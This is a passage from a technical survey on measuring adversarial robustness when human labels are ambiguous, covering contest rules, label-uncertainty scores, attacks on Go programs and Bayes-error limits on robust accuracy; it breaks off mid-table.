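At least three paid labellers, or "taskers", look at each image. They say whether it contains a bird or a depiction of one, and then answer the same question about a bicycle. For each question they choose between "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two unsure answers, one leaning each way. To choose a definite answer, a tasker must be confident that no other tasker would guess the opposite. Someone who recognises a well-camouflaged bird but expects others to miss it should choose an unsure answer. This rule helps a small panel catch images that a larger panel would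 disagree about.

The taskers then outline the largest bird or bicycle. It must fill at least half the image, be entirely inside the frame and have nothing in front of it. It must be real, not a toy, painting or sculpture, although a photorealistic rendering is allowed. If any tasker is unsure, the organisers reject the image.

Defenders who think an accepted image is ambiguous can appeal to a review board, which either hires more taskers or decides for itself. Attackers can appeal only in exceptional cases, because the organisers expected them to upload a similar image instead. These repeated attempts weaken the requirement that taskers be unanimous. Suppose 60% of all possible taskers would be certain about an image. Three taskers would all be certain only 22% of the time, but a team that used its daily allowance of ten submissions on similar versions would have a 91% chance of getting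 at least one accepted. Showing every winning image to ten new taskers would catch nearly all such cases, since all ten would be certain less than 1% of the time.

### What became of the contest

Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* opened a warm-up round in 2018, with fixed attacks instead of human opponents. The contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives the results:

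| Model | Date | Clean images | Rotated and shifted | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These accuracies are at 80% coverage, meaning that the model answers 80% of the images. A perfect score on 1,000 attacked images can leave out the 200 the model was least confident about. The attacks were also easy to defeat by accident. Brown and colleagues describe a defence that stops both pixel attacks completely by adding random noise and rounding the model's outputs to 0 or 1. The rounding is a form of gradient masking, so the model's mistakes remain. Qin and Uesato's entry scored 100% without such a trick, but the score alone can't rule one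 out, so the organisers planned a second phase with human attackers.

That phase seems never to have begun. According to a status note from April 2020, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue's listing *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025, shows no change to the code since September 2020. So the contest produced a careful set of rules for judging unrestricted attacks, but no evidence of how well a model would withstand them.

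### What an agreement filter removes

The strict rules exclude much of what a working system sees. A car's camera often captures a bicycle that is far away, half behind a van or partly outside the image, and any of these would disqualify the picture. Even a bicycle with a rider would probably fail, because the rider's legs cover part of it. A model could therefore win the contest and still be unreliable on most bicycles in traffic.

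Excluding borderline images also hides a failure that matters in use. If a shape in the fog might be a cyclist, a safe model should express doubt, and a model that confidently reports an empty road is dangerous. The contest can't penalise that model, because no panel would agree on a label for the image. Testers can partly make up for this by publishing the rejected images with their votes, so that others can see how a model behaves on them.

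Human review also limits the scale of the test. If 20 teams each submitted ten images a day and three taskers judged each image, the test would require 54,000 judgements over the 90 days. An automatic attack on a fixed-label benchmark requires no human judgements and can try thousands of altered versions of one picture to produce a single result.

Abstention can conceal a different weakness. In the contest, a model that abstains on every attacked image is unbeaten if it answers at least 80% of a private set of clean images without a mistake. This is reasonable if a person can take over whenever the model abstains. But an attacker who wants to disable a content filter or stop a delivery robot may only need the model to abstain. Test results should therefore include both the number of confident mistakes and the share of attacked images the model answered. Testers could also give credit for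 abstaining only on images that people disagree about.

### Keeping an uncertain category

In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the doubtful pictures and put them in a separate category. Their test has 900 pictures and ten labels, all familiar mammals such as the tiger, zebra and elephant. They chose biological species because everyday categories overlap (they note that a dictionary definition of "automobile" can include trucks), and two zoologists checked the choice.

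| Group | Pictures | Contents | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-Act | 300 | Ordinary photographs, animals in odd surroundings, photographs with adversarial noise | The known species |
| Must-Abstain | 400 | Other objects, invented hybrids, close relatives such as donkeys, drawings and sculptures | The designers' rule |
| Uncertain | 200 | Photographs cropped, blurred or otherwise degraded at ten levels | Votes of 134 people per picture |

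For the uncertain pictures, workers on Mechanical Turk chose either a mammal or a single option covering "none of the 10 mammals", "uncertain" and "unrecognizable". The resulting label distribution includes a share for abstention, which CIFAR-10H lacks. But the combined option records the same answer for a person who clearly sees a truck and a person who sees only a smear. The researchers also showed each worker ten degraded pictures of other things and discarded the results of anyone who named a mammal in one of them. This removed the people most inclined to guess, so the panel may have been more cautious than the public.

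Lee and colleagues chose a sample of 134 people to estimate the share giving each answer to within 5 percentage points. By the usual formula for a 95% margin of error, the estimates are that precise only when about 90% or more of people give the same answer. The margin is about 8.5 points for a picture that divides people evenly, so the estimates are least precise for the most ambiguous pictures.

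An answer in the Must-Abstain group can be undisputed only because of a rule. Everyone sees an elephant in a drawing of one. A model should abstain on the drawing only because the designers decided that drawings don't count, just as Brown and colleagues excluded toy birds. A developer who hasn't read the rule would have good reason to call "elephant" correct.

To compare a model's probabilities q with people's shares p, Lee and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have nothing in common:

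distance = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ))

They recommend it partly because it should take account of how a model distributes its uncertainty. Their example is a picture that everyone gives the first of three labels, with one model assigning probabilities of (0.3, 0, 0.7) and another (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). But the distance is √(1 − √0.3), or 0.67, for both. When people are unanimous, the distance depends only on the probability that the model gives to their label. The way the model distributes the remaining probability can affect the distance only when people disagree about the picture.

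Their second score gives a model 1 point for doing what people do, 0 for abstaining on a clear mammal, and −c for a wrong answer. An uncertain picture counts as a clear mammal if more than half of the panel named the right species. Otherwise the model should abstain, though it loses no points for naming the species correctly. The best of 40 combinations of network and abstention method scored 526 with c = 0 and −115,124 with c = 450. The difference implies 257 wrong answers, or more than one for every four pictures.

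A model that abstained on everything would score at least 400 whatever the value of c, because it would be right on all 400 Must-Abstain pictures and never incur a penalty. Even with no penalty for mistakes, 32 of the 40 combinations scored below 400. These networks dated from 2023 or earlier and were trained only on clear photographs, so the results are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a score that gives credit for abstention should be reported with the "always abstain" score as a baseline.

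### Easy questions asked many times

The most recent of these tests, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), applies an agreement filter to current models. Its questions are simple for people, but at least one leading model had answered each of them wrongly. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The final test has 136 families of questions, each with an original and three close variants, and 79 of the families use images.

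The researchers selected questions that had caused errors, but they did not perturb them to attack each model under test. A separate attack on each model would presumably find more failures. Sixteen of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so most of the results show how far failures found in earlier models carry over to newer ones.

Four people answered each original question without tools such as a calculator or search engine. The researchers kept a question if at least three people answered it correctly, and 251 of 315 questions passed. This threshold is lenient, because a question that 40% of people get wrong would still pass 48% of the time. An audit then removed another 115 families because of ambiguity, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

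A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the person's mistake and only four to a fault in the question, but the audit later found faults that justified discarding 46% of the surviving families. Some of those faults were in the variants or the grading, so the human answers couldn't have revealed them. Even so, three matching answers out of four are not enough to show that a question is sound. The filters also removed every question on analogies, probability and dates, so the test no longer covers those topics.

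Each model answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate the chance that the model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 tries in total.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
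| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Disagreement among people doesn't explain these failures. Thirteen of the 18 models did worse on the 86 families whose original question all four people had answered correctly than on the other 50. If doubtful questions were the main cause, the models should have done better on those 86.

However, people saw only the originals, and the other three-quarters of the questions rely on the researchers' own audit. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the family's other three questions. The variant had passed the audit and may simply be harder, but a faulty reference answer would also produce this many independent failures. Showing the variant to 20 people would settle the question. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the models'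 failures, and it judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly right. However, Claude was also one of the models under test, so it may share the others' mistakes.

Nobody has measured a human equivalent of the 16-try score. On the final set of original questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. If people's errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because people's errors cluster on particular questions. The test shows that models fail on questions that people can answer, but not that a person would be more consistent.

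| Test | Who confirms the answers | What happens to unclear items | Who checks the altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | At least three taskers, all certain | Rejected | The same kind of panel |
| Lee and colleagues | The designers, or 134 people for a degraded picture | Kept, with their vote shares | People for degraded pictures; noisy ones keep the original species |
| Kelly and colleagues | Three of four people, then an audit | Removed | The researchers' audit |

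A short, definite reference answer can still be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a close review of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level problems. A program could check every answer by exact match, yet 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible.

### Answers that follow from a rule

Agreement is unnecessary if the label follows from a rule that anyone can apply. One example is the two-sphere task, which *Adversarial Spheres* (Justin Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced and Jacobsen and colleagues later used. A tester can check the label of any attacked point by measuring its distance from the centre.

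Gilmer and colleagues proved that even a very accurate model is easy to attack in this setting. Suppose a model misclassifies one in a thousand points on the inner sphere in 500 dimensions. However those errors are arranged, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about 3.09/√500 = 0.14, less than half the 0.3 gap to the outer sphere. The attacker can stay on the inner sphere, so the correct label never changes and nobody can dispute the error.

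Eitan Richardson and Yair Weiss brought the idea closer to photographs by generating realistic artificial images from known probability distributions. This let them compute the Bayes classifier, which researchers can only guess at for real pictures. When this ideal classifier was provably robust, convolutional networks trained on the same images were still easy to fool. For those images, at least, a robust solution existed, and the weakness came from what the networks had learned.

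Logic problems allow the same certainty. In a satisfiability problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true. Take the clauses "A or B" and "not A, or C". Making A and C true satisfies both. If an attacker adds the clause "B or C", the answer is still "yes", because the same values satisfy the new clause. If the answer is "no", no added clause can change it. Simon Geisler and colleagues (2021) used changes of this kind, whose effect on the answer they could prove, to attack neural networks that solve satisfiability and route-planning problems. They found that the networks were not robust to small changes.

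### Blunders in Go

Go programs allow a similar test on systems that play far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules determine the winner of a finished game and, in principle, the best move in any position, but nobody can compute that move.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used a stronger program than the one under test as the judge. Their attack takes a position from a recorded game of Go and adds one or two "meaningless" stones, which change the judge's estimate of the chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. The attack succeeds if the program under test chose a good move before the change and now chooses one that lowers its chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. The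 original move must also still be good, so that a person can compare the two.

The main target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In 13 of 19 games, the attack found at least one altered position where KataGo chose a losing move after examining 50 positions. The attack searched hundreds of thousands of altered positions per game, so this result doesn't measure the share of positions in which KataGo blunders.

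The judge was also KataGo, examining 800 positions per move, so it could make the same mistakes as the target. Lan and colleagues reduced this risk by making the judge consider the move that had been best before the change. They also had three amateurs look at 100 of the examples. The amateurs agreed every time that the added stones were meaningless, quickly in 90% of cases and after longer thought and discussion in the rest. They could tell that the target's move was a mistake in every case where it had chosen without looking ahead, but in only 70% of cases where it had looked ahead. For the other 30% of those cases, the judge's verdict is the only evidence of a mistake.

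The paper calls the blunders obvious even to beginners, but the weakest of the three amateurs was an experienced player and the strongest held a high amateur rank. All three had also seen the better move. A proper test of the claim would use a panel of beginners who had not seen it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo takes recent moves into account, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Wang and colleagues instead trained an opponent that plays whole games by the ordinary rules, so the final score determines whether the attack worked.

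Even the final score depended on a convention. Their first opponent tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while a few doomed stones remained in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally remove such stones before counting, which would give KataGo the win, but under the computer rules it was trained to use, the stones stay and it loses. Lan and colleagues don't accept this as a real defeat. Everyone agrees on what is on the board but not on the rule for judging it, as in the dispute over whether a label should follow a picture's origin or its appearance.

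The next attack avoids the dispute, because no panel has to decide whether KataGo's defeats count. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too early and trained a new opponent, which gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo lost 1,007 of 1,052 games while examining 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. The opponent loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific flaw.

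In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the flaw. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and they also trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They then trained fresh opponents against each:

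| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the known attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on the known attack, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers. Another new opponent won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. But each defence lost many games to some variation of the ring attack, even though people who know the trick find all the variations easy to answer. The same happens with image classifiers, where a defence that stops a fixed attack often fails against an attack designed to beat it.

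### What undisputed failures prove

Models fail on adversarial examples in spheres, logic problems and Go, even though the correct answers are definite. Adversarial weakness therefore does not require ambiguous labels. Nor does it require poor average ability, since KataGo beats every human professional.

KataGo's defeats don't show that ambiguity is unimportant for photographs. If a model fails on 100 attacked pictures, the attack may have changed the meaning of five of them or of 95, and only people looking at the pictures can tell how many. Results from Go therefore don't affect Bartoldson and colleagues' count of invalid pictures for the leading CIFAR-10 model. Win rates in Go also aren't comparable with robust accuracy, because an attacker has a hundred or more moves in which to cause one fatal mistake, while a model gives one answer per photograph.

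Tasks with computable answers also leave out the hardest part of perception. KataGo receives the exact position and colour of every stone, so it never has to distinguish a black stone from a shadow in a blurry image. A photograph may not contain enough information to settle what it shows, and careful observers may disagree about it. Tests with only clear answers can't show whether a model recognises such cases or guesses.

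Kelly and colleagues' results suggest that success on visual questions is a poor predictor of success on mathematical and rule-following ones, and vice versa. Before filtering, people did better on the visual questions (84% correct) than on the mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). The models did worse on visual questions (83%) than on mathematical ones (98%). The people and the models didn't answer exactly the same questions, so only the order is comparable. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its 16-try score on mathematical questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

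## Scoring models on ambiguous images and estimating the highest reachable score

A test with only undisputed images can't measure how a model handles images that people disagree about. If the test includes them, scoring against a single label will mark some reasonable answers wrong, and a score of 100% may be impossible. The tester then needs a scoring rule that allows for disagreement and an estimate of the highest score any model could reach.

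### One picture under six scoring rules

Suppose 50 people label a blurry CIFAR-10 picture. Thirty answer "cat", 18 "dog" and two "frog", so the shares are 60%, 36% and 4%. The dataset's label is "cat". Three models give these probabilities for "cat", "dog" and "frog":

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 55%, 40%, 5% | 42%, 53%, 5% |
| Model D | 96%, 3%, 1% | 90%, 3%, 7% |
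| Model E | 60%, 36%, 4% | 30%, 20%, 50% |

To keep the example simple, assume that people would vote the same way on the attacked versions, and that no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. Each model abstains if its highest probability is below 65%, but only under the last rule in this table:

| Scoring rule | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single label, "cat" | Fails | Passes | Fails |
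| Any label with at least 20% of the votes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Top-2 robustness | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Relaxed top-2 robustness | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Distance from the votes (0 is best) | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Abstain unless a label has 70% of the votes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The single-label rule favours model D, which gives "cat" a probability close to 1 even though two-fifths of the viewers disagree. Developers can exploit this rule by training a model to predict whichever valid label the dataset tends to use. Some ImageNet models seem to have learned this for desktop computers.

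Accepting any label with enough votes treats "dog" as a reasonable answer. The result depends on the threshold, since C would fail if a label needed 40% of the votes. The attack also has to search for a label that the rule rejects. A standard attack searches for any label other than "cat" and may stop at "dog", even if a different perturbation would have produced "frog". If the results of such an attack are simply rescored under the new rule, the score will be too high.

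### Letting the model name several labels

Researchers often score ImageNet models by top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the model's k highest-scoring labels. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, looked for an equivalent for attacked inputs. One case that motivated them is a picture with two subjects, where the choice of label is arbitrary.

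The obvious definition requires the set of the model's top k labels to stay the same throughout the norm ball, which can be stricter than ordinary robustness. Model D always predicts "cat", but it fails for k = 2 because its second-ranked label changes from "dog" to "frog". Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed version requires the set to stay the same for at least one k up to a limit K, so D passes with k = 1 and C with k = 2.

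They also show how a network can certify this property. Suppose it scores "cat" 5.0, "dog" 4.6, "frog" 1.0 and every other label lower, and suppose no perturbation within the budget can change the gap between two scores by more than 1.5. "Cat" leads "dog" by only 0.4, so an attack might reverse their order. But "dog" leads "frog" by 3.6, so no attack within the budget can push either "cat" or "dog" out of the top two. The network can therefore guarantee the pair, but not the single answer "cat". If it can't guarantee any set of up to K labels, it abstains.

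The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model that always ranks "frog" and "truck" highest would pass. With K = 10, every CIFAR-10 model would pass, because the dataset has only ten labels. A tester therefore has to keep K small and check that the guaranteed labels are acceptable.

Leino and Fredrikson also propose affinity sets, which list the labels that may appear together. A tester could allow "cat" with "dog" but not "cat" with "frog". Because these sets apply to categories rather than individual pictures, they would also allow a model to switch between "cat" and "dog" on a picture that clearly shows a cat.

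*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows how much a model's score can rise when it is allowed k guesses instead of one. On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, certified accuracy was 46.6% for k = 1, 57.8% for k = 3 and 62.8% for k = 5. Ambiguity can't explain all of this rise, because k = 5 gives the model four extra guesses even on images with only one valid label.

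### Comparing probabilities with votes

A tester can also compare the model's probabilities q with the vote shares p. The table above uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they match:

distance = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For model C this is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.42) + 0.36 ln(0.36/0.53) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.05) ≈ 0.07. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means a model gets its best expected score only by predicting the true shares.

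*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) measured how much information majority labels discard on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes per picture. An ideal predictor that knew only each picture's majority label would match that label every time, but its probabilities would differ from the votes by 0.095 nats on average. A network trained on the votes matched the majority label on 76.5% of pictures, and its probabilities differed from the votes by 0.62 nats. Its ordinary prediction errors mattered much more than the information lost by taking a majority.

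Distance scores can be misleading measures of adversarial robustness. Model E scores better than D, although E's leading answer is "frog", which only two people chose. A developer can also improve the score without changing any of the model's leading answers. Taking the square root of each of D's probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 68%, 12% and 19%, which lowers D's distance from 0.63 to 0.24. This helps anyone who uses the probabilities, but it doesn't make the model's choice of label more robust.

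Abstention rules can hide errors in a similar way. E passes because its 50% confidence in "frog" is too low to answer, so it abstains. The *VisAlign* test showed that a model can score well by always abstaining if the rule gives credit for abstention.

The scoring rule can change which model looks best, even without an attack. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) found in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that accounting for confidence in yes-or-no labels significantly changed model rankings on medical images. Kang and Mussmann found that a fine-tuned language model made fewer errors on toxic comments than a simple word-based model (4.7% against 5.3%), but both had an error rate of 1.8% when they weighted errors by the annotators' agreement.

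All these rules treat the panel's vote shares as exact. In a 2023 study of AI systems for diagnosing skin conditions, David Stutz, Ali Taylan Cemgil and colleagues instead treated the experts' opinions as evidence about the true label distribution, and averaged a model's score over the distributions that remained plausible.

In the cat example, if every possible split between "cat" and "dog" was equally likely beforehand, a vote of 30 to 18 leaves about a 96% chance that "cat" would beat "dog" among all viewers. Answering "cat" would then earn 0.96 points and "dog" 0.04. If only five people had voted, three for "cat" and two for "dog", the answers would earn 0.66 and 0.34. This scoring method corrects for small panels but doesn't give lasting credit to a minority view, since "cat" would earn the whole point with thousands of votes in the same proportions.

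If a test only asks models to name what a picture shows, the easiest rule to justify is accepting every label that gets more than a fixed share of the votes. The tester has to set that share in advance and direct the attack at the labels the rule rejects. Distance scores are more useful when a person or another program will act on the model's probabilities.

### How doubtful is the assigned label?

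Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measure how well the votes support the label that the dataset assigned:

label uncertainty = 1 − share for the assigned label + largest share for any other label

For the cat picture, this is 1 − 0.60 + 0.36 = 0.76. The score is 0 when everyone chose the assigned label, 1 when another label was as popular as the assigned one, and 2 when everyone chose the same other label. If the dataset had labelled this picture "dog", its score would be 1 − 0.36 + 0.60 = 1.24. The score therefore reflects mislabelling as well as ambiguity, whereas entropy would be the same with either label.

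The score also depends on how the other votes are distributed. If the 20 people who didn't answer "cat" had split evenly among five labels, the score would be only 0.48, because no other label would have come close to "cat" in votes.

Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H's votes to score CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures and found that more than 80% score below 0.1 and about 2% score above 0.7. They also report about 400 pictures above 1.2, which conflicts with the 2% figure, because 2% of the test set is only about 200 pictures.

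Models misclassify ambiguous images more often than clear ones. Zhang and Evans took robust models from RobustBench and averaged the label uncertainty of the unaltered images that each one misclassified. These averages were between 0.17 and 0.23, while the average for the whole test set was below 0.1. Among the models they trained themselves, the more accurate ones had higher averages.

Most errors still occur on pictures clearer than the cat in the example. Scores can't be negative, so even if a model's errors average 0.23, at most 30% of them can score 0.76 or more (0.23 / 0.76 = 0.30).

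### Estimating a limit from a model's errors

Zhang and Evans used label uncertainty to estimate how robust a model can be if it makes some errors. The inputs that the model mislabels form its error region. An attacker can fool the model on any image within distance ε of this region, so the model's robust accuracy depends on how many images are that close.

Mahloujifar and colleagues had earlier estimated a limit on robustness by searching for the error region of a given size that has the fewest other images close enough to be perturbed into it. No model with that error rate could be more robust. But the search ignored labels, so the region it found could be full of clear pictures of cats, which no good model would mislabel. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17.

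For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a clean error of 8%, this lowered the estimated limit from about 90% to 82%. At the 82% limit, the model mislabels 8% of the unmodified images, and about another 10% are close enough to the error region for an attacker to push them into it. The best robust model at the time reached 66% robust accuracy, so the new limit explains only part of its shortfall from 100%.

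The limit depends heavily on the clean error. Zhang and Evans also ran the search for a clean error of about 5%, with these results on pictures that they had not used in the search:

| ℓ∞ budget | Limit without the votes | Limit with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |

At 8/255, label uncertainty now lowers the limit by only 1.4 points, and the estimate with votes varied by about one point between runs.

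The 82% limit therefore applies only to models that mislabel at least 8% of unaltered pictures and whose errors have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. The top model on RobustBench mislabels 6.32% of unaltered pictures, so the limit doesn't apply to it. Linear interpolation between the estimates for 5% and 8% error would put its limit at about 87%, well above its robust accuracy of 73.71%.

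Many older models on the leaderboard have a clean error of at least 8%. The best of these has a robust accuracy of 66.10%, and all eleven models ranked above it have a clean error below 8%. Later developers raised robust accuracy while also reducing clean error below 8%, so their progress neither confirms nor refutes the 82% estimate.

The estimated limit is also not a proven maximum. Zhang and Evans's program builds the error region one piece at a time, each time adding the piece that exposes the fewest additional pictures. A better search might find a region that exposes fewer pictures overall, which would raise the limit. Because the method starts from a given error rate, it sets no limit for a model that makes no errors.

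### Leaving out the most doubtful pictures

Zhang and Evans also tested letting a model abstain on the pictures with the highest label uncertainty, using a robust model that Yair Carmon and colleagues had trained in 2019. Abstaining on the top 2% raised its clean accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and its robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. If the model had failed on all of those pictures, its robust accuracy would have risen to 60.7%.

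From these percentages we can work out how the model did on the 200 or so pictures it was allowed to skip. It labelled about 120 of them (60%) correctly before the attack, but only about 30 (15%) under attack. On the rest, its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. Doubtful pictures were therefore easier to attack, but there were too few to affect the overall score much.

Zhang and Evans, not the model, picked out these pictures, using about 50 human votes per picture, which nobody will have for new pictures in ordinary use. They tried replacing the votes with a program that uses a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels. More than 30% of the pictures it flagged had a label uncertainty of 0, and fewer than a quarter had one above 0.5.

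### The error that no classifier can avoid

Another way to estimate a limit starts from the Bayes classifier, the ideal classifier that always picks the most probable label. Its error rate is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = the average, over all pictures, of (1 − the probability of the most probable label)

If we treat vote shares as probabilities, the cat picture contributes 0.40 to the estimated minimum error. But averaging CIFAR-10H's votes this way gives a minimum that is too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) shows that a vision transformer, a type of neural network, made fewer errors than that. The likely reason is that CIFAR-10's labels effectively describe the original, larger pictures, while CIFAR-10H's annotators saw only the shrunken versions. The votes measure what people could see, and a network can sometimes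 recover the original label from details that people miss.

Requiring robustness can raise the unavoidable error even when every label is certain. Suppose pictures are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and every picture below 5 is certainly a cat and every picture above 5 is certainly a dog. The Bayes error is zero. But if the perturbation budget is 1 and the model must give each picture's original label throughout its norm ball, a cat at 4.5 and a dog at 5.5 require different labels for the same pictures between them. A model that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 5 fails this requirement for all pictures between 4 and 6, which are 20% of the total. Moving the switch doesn't reduce that share, so the highest possible robust accuracy is 80%.

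*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) applies this idea to real datasets. Zhang and Sun spread each image's label over its norm ball, add up the overlapping labels, and calculate how often they conflict. For CIFAR-10, they conclude that no classifier can exceed 67.49% robust accuracy. The best certified result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

Their limit is for a budget of 2/255, not the usual 8/255. A model's robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high as at 8/255, because the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. The top model on RobustBench scores 73.71% at 8/255, which already exceeds the supposed maximum for 2/255. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, but the limit could hold only if AutoAttack missed successful attacks within 2/255 on at least 6% of the images.

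More likely, the 67.49% figure is wrong. Nobody knows the true distribution of cats and dogs among all possible pictures, so Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a smooth bump of probability around each known picture. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the known pictures are very thinly scattered, and the bumps can overlap where no real pictures would occur.

They also discuss a stricter limit, under which no model can be robust on a picture whose label is at all uncertain. They note that more than a third of CIFAR-10's test pictures have uncertain labels in CIFAR-10H. Taken literally, the stricter limit would make robustness impossible on any picture with one dissenting vote out of 50, so stray clicks alone would rule out many clear pictures.

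*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, a 2024 companion paper by Zhang and Sun, shows that the limit rises if the test allows a small share of wrong answers within each norm ball. Suppose the test on the line from 0 to 10 allows wrong answers on 10% of each ball. A cat at 4.2 now passes, because only the stretch from 5 to 5.2, a tenth of its ball, gets the answer "dog". The share of failures drops from 20% to 16%. This measure makes sense for random disturbances, but an attacker would look for the wrong answers that the test allows.

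### Differently labelled pictures are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, give evidence against a low limit. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest training picture with a different label. The smallest distances they found were much larger than the usual budgets. The table gives both in steps on the 255-step scale:

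| Dataset | Closest pair of training pictures | Closest pair of a test and a training picture | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 8 |
| SVHN | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 1.3 |
| MNIST | 188 | 207 | 25.5 |

With a budget of 8 steps, two norm balls can overlap only if their centres are within 16 steps of each other, but the closest differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 are 54 steps apart.

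Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever pictures with different labels are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the attacker's budget. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves a cat picture by at most ε, the result is still within ε of a cat but more than ε from any picture with another label, so the answer remains "cat". In the line example, this condition corresponds to removing all the pictures between 4 and 6, which eliminates the conflicts and raises the highest possible robust accuracy from 80% to 100%.

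They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods and isn't inherent in the data. The robust networks they tested did much better on training pictures than on new ones, and a standard technique for reducing that gap also improved robustness.

The proof shows that a perfect classifier exists, but not that anyone could find it from the training pictures alone. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only existing pictures, and that a larger collection might contain similar pictures with different labels. They had to set aside a few exceptions, including an SVHN picture that appears twice with different labels. The full ImageNet has many more such duplicates, including the 797 validation pictures that Vasudevan and colleagues matched to differently labelled copies. The distance between such copies is zero, so no classifier can match both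 labels.

### How both findings can be true

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart labelled pictures are, while CIFAR-10H's votes show how clearly people recognise each one. A blurry cat can be 60 steps from the nearest picture labelled "dog" and still look like a dog to 18 of 50 people. Distances also depend on backgrounds, lighting and position, so a large distance doesn't mean people can easily tell the animals apart.

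The separation result also uses the fixed-label definition. It guarantees that a classifier could keep each picture's original label throughout the norm ball, but not that people would. On MNIST, the closest digits with different labels are 188 steps apart, so norm balls around them don't overlap at a budget of 0.3, or about 77 steps. Yet at that budget, Tramèr and colleagues changed the label that people gave to more than a fifth of digits. Yang and colleagues' perfect classifier would keep the old labels, because the altered digits were still closer to their originals than to any real digit with a different label.

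The estimates for CIFAR-10 therefore answer different questions:

| Estimate | ℓ∞ budget | Highest robust accuracy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
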